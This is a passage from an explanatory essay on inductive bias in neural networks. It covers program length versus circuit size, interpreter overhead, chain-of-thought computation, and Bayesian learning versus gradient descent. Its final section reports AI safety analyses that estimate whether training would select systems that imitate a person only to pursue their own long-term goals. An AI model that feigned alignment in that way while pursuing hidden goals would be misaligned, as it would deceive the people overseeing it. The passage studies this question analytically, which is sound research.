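because B can run the interpreter on A's shortest program for f. If the interpreter has 10,000 bits, a 200-bit program for A takes at most 10,200 bits on B, whether its loop runs 20 times or a million times. Goodfire shows that much the same holds for machines with limited time and memory, as long as B has somewhat more of both.

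Treating a neural network as just another machine would require such a bound in both directions. One direction holds because a program can simulate any network, so a function with a large P(f) must have a short program. This is the simplicity-bias bound. The other direction would require some of the network's weights to act as an interpreter and others to store the program.

A network of fixed depth cannot interpret programs of every running time. An interpreter is a loop that reads an instruction, carries it out and moves on to the next. Without a shortcut, a network that runs T instructions in one pass needs T copies of the interpreter's basic step. If each copy takes 1,000 bits to specify in the weights, running 20 instructions takes 20,000 bits and running a million takes a billion.

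For a fixed T and input length, the extra cost is still constant, but it increases with T. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so an extra cost that grows with running time prevents the two measures from being equivalent.

Goodfire calls the missing direction likely false for arbitrary architectures, because its definition of a network includes a family of polynomials with adjustable coefficients, which cannot simulate a computer.

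Goodfire proves an error guarantee for all these architectures, including MLPs. If a fraction q of the weight settings closely matches some good predictor on every input, Bayesian learning does at most −log₂ q bits worse than that predictor, plus a small allowance for the imperfect match. This is the earlier guarantee with −log₂ q in place of the program length L. It doesn't establish that q is large for functions with short programs.

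### How much chain of thought restores

A transformer that reads back its own output can run its layers any number of times, so it can act as an interpreter. Computational Complexity (2026) notes that networks with about a hundred layers cannot carry out some efficient computations in one pass. Models can get around this limit by reasoning in text or by writing code and running it.

A network that can run every program does not necessarily favour short ones. *Proof idea* outlines a construction in which some layers simulate a universal machine and the rest store its program. A short program would leave most of the storage unused. If the unused weights could take any value, shortening the program by one bit would double the share of weight settings that implement it, as with the 100-bit strings.

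However, the unused weights are still partly constrained. An unused ReLU unit stays off only if its added constant is negative enough to outweigh its other inputs, which restricts all its weights. In an early version of the construction, the weight precision needed for each program bit also grew with the network's width. If one program bit used 100 bits of precision, the guarantee for a 200-bit program would allow 20,000 bits of excess error instead of 200.

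The later *From SLT to AIT* still leaves the proof for transformers with a chain of thought unfinished. Goodfire suggests that the ability to simulate a universal machine may not be enough to make a model favour short programs. Musat likewise doubts that looped transformers with random weights would favour them in this way.

The text of a chain of thought also grows with the number of rounds, and program length does not reflect this growth. A million rounds of `step` take at least a million symbols, unless the model can run code instead.

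### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

These guarantees all concern a learner that considers every weight setting at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) compared the probability that SGD ends at a given function with the Bayesian probability of that function. Skalse uses this work to argue that SGD and Bayesian learning are similar enough for the architecture to explain most of a network's inductive bias.

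*Proof idea* itself gives parity as an example of something that Bayesian learning can do and SGD cannot. A Bayesian learner considers every subset of the bits at once, so, unlike gradient descent, it can find the right subset even if partly correct ones predict no better than chance.

In a discussion of the talk behind *Proof idea*, critics generalised from this case, arguing that each training step favours a simple change to what the network already computes. They concluded that a short program is learnable only if a series of gradual improvements leads to it from random weights. The speaker agreed that the talk had been a simplified first approximation.

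### Guesses about internal algorithms

Some AI safety researchers have assumed that training favours short programs, and used this to estimate which internal algorithm it would select. One analysis compared systems that just imitate a person with systems that have long-term goals and imitate the person only to achieve those goals. If probability halves with every additional bit, a program 20 bits shorter is about a million times as likely. The plain imitators mostly came out as more likely. According to the analysis, however, its assumptions did not fit current systems, which seemed to rely more on circuits and on interpolating between examples.

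The ranking could change if it were based on circuit size instead of program length. A system that plans by generating and comparing thousands of options has a short program, because one loop handles them all. A network doing this in a single pass would need a circuit large enough for all the comparisons, so a preference for small circuits would count against this planner. Most of this disadvantage disappears if the system can plan in a chain of thought. A more basic criticism is that training adjusts the weights of a single circuit of fixed size, rather than choosing among programs or circuits of different lengths.
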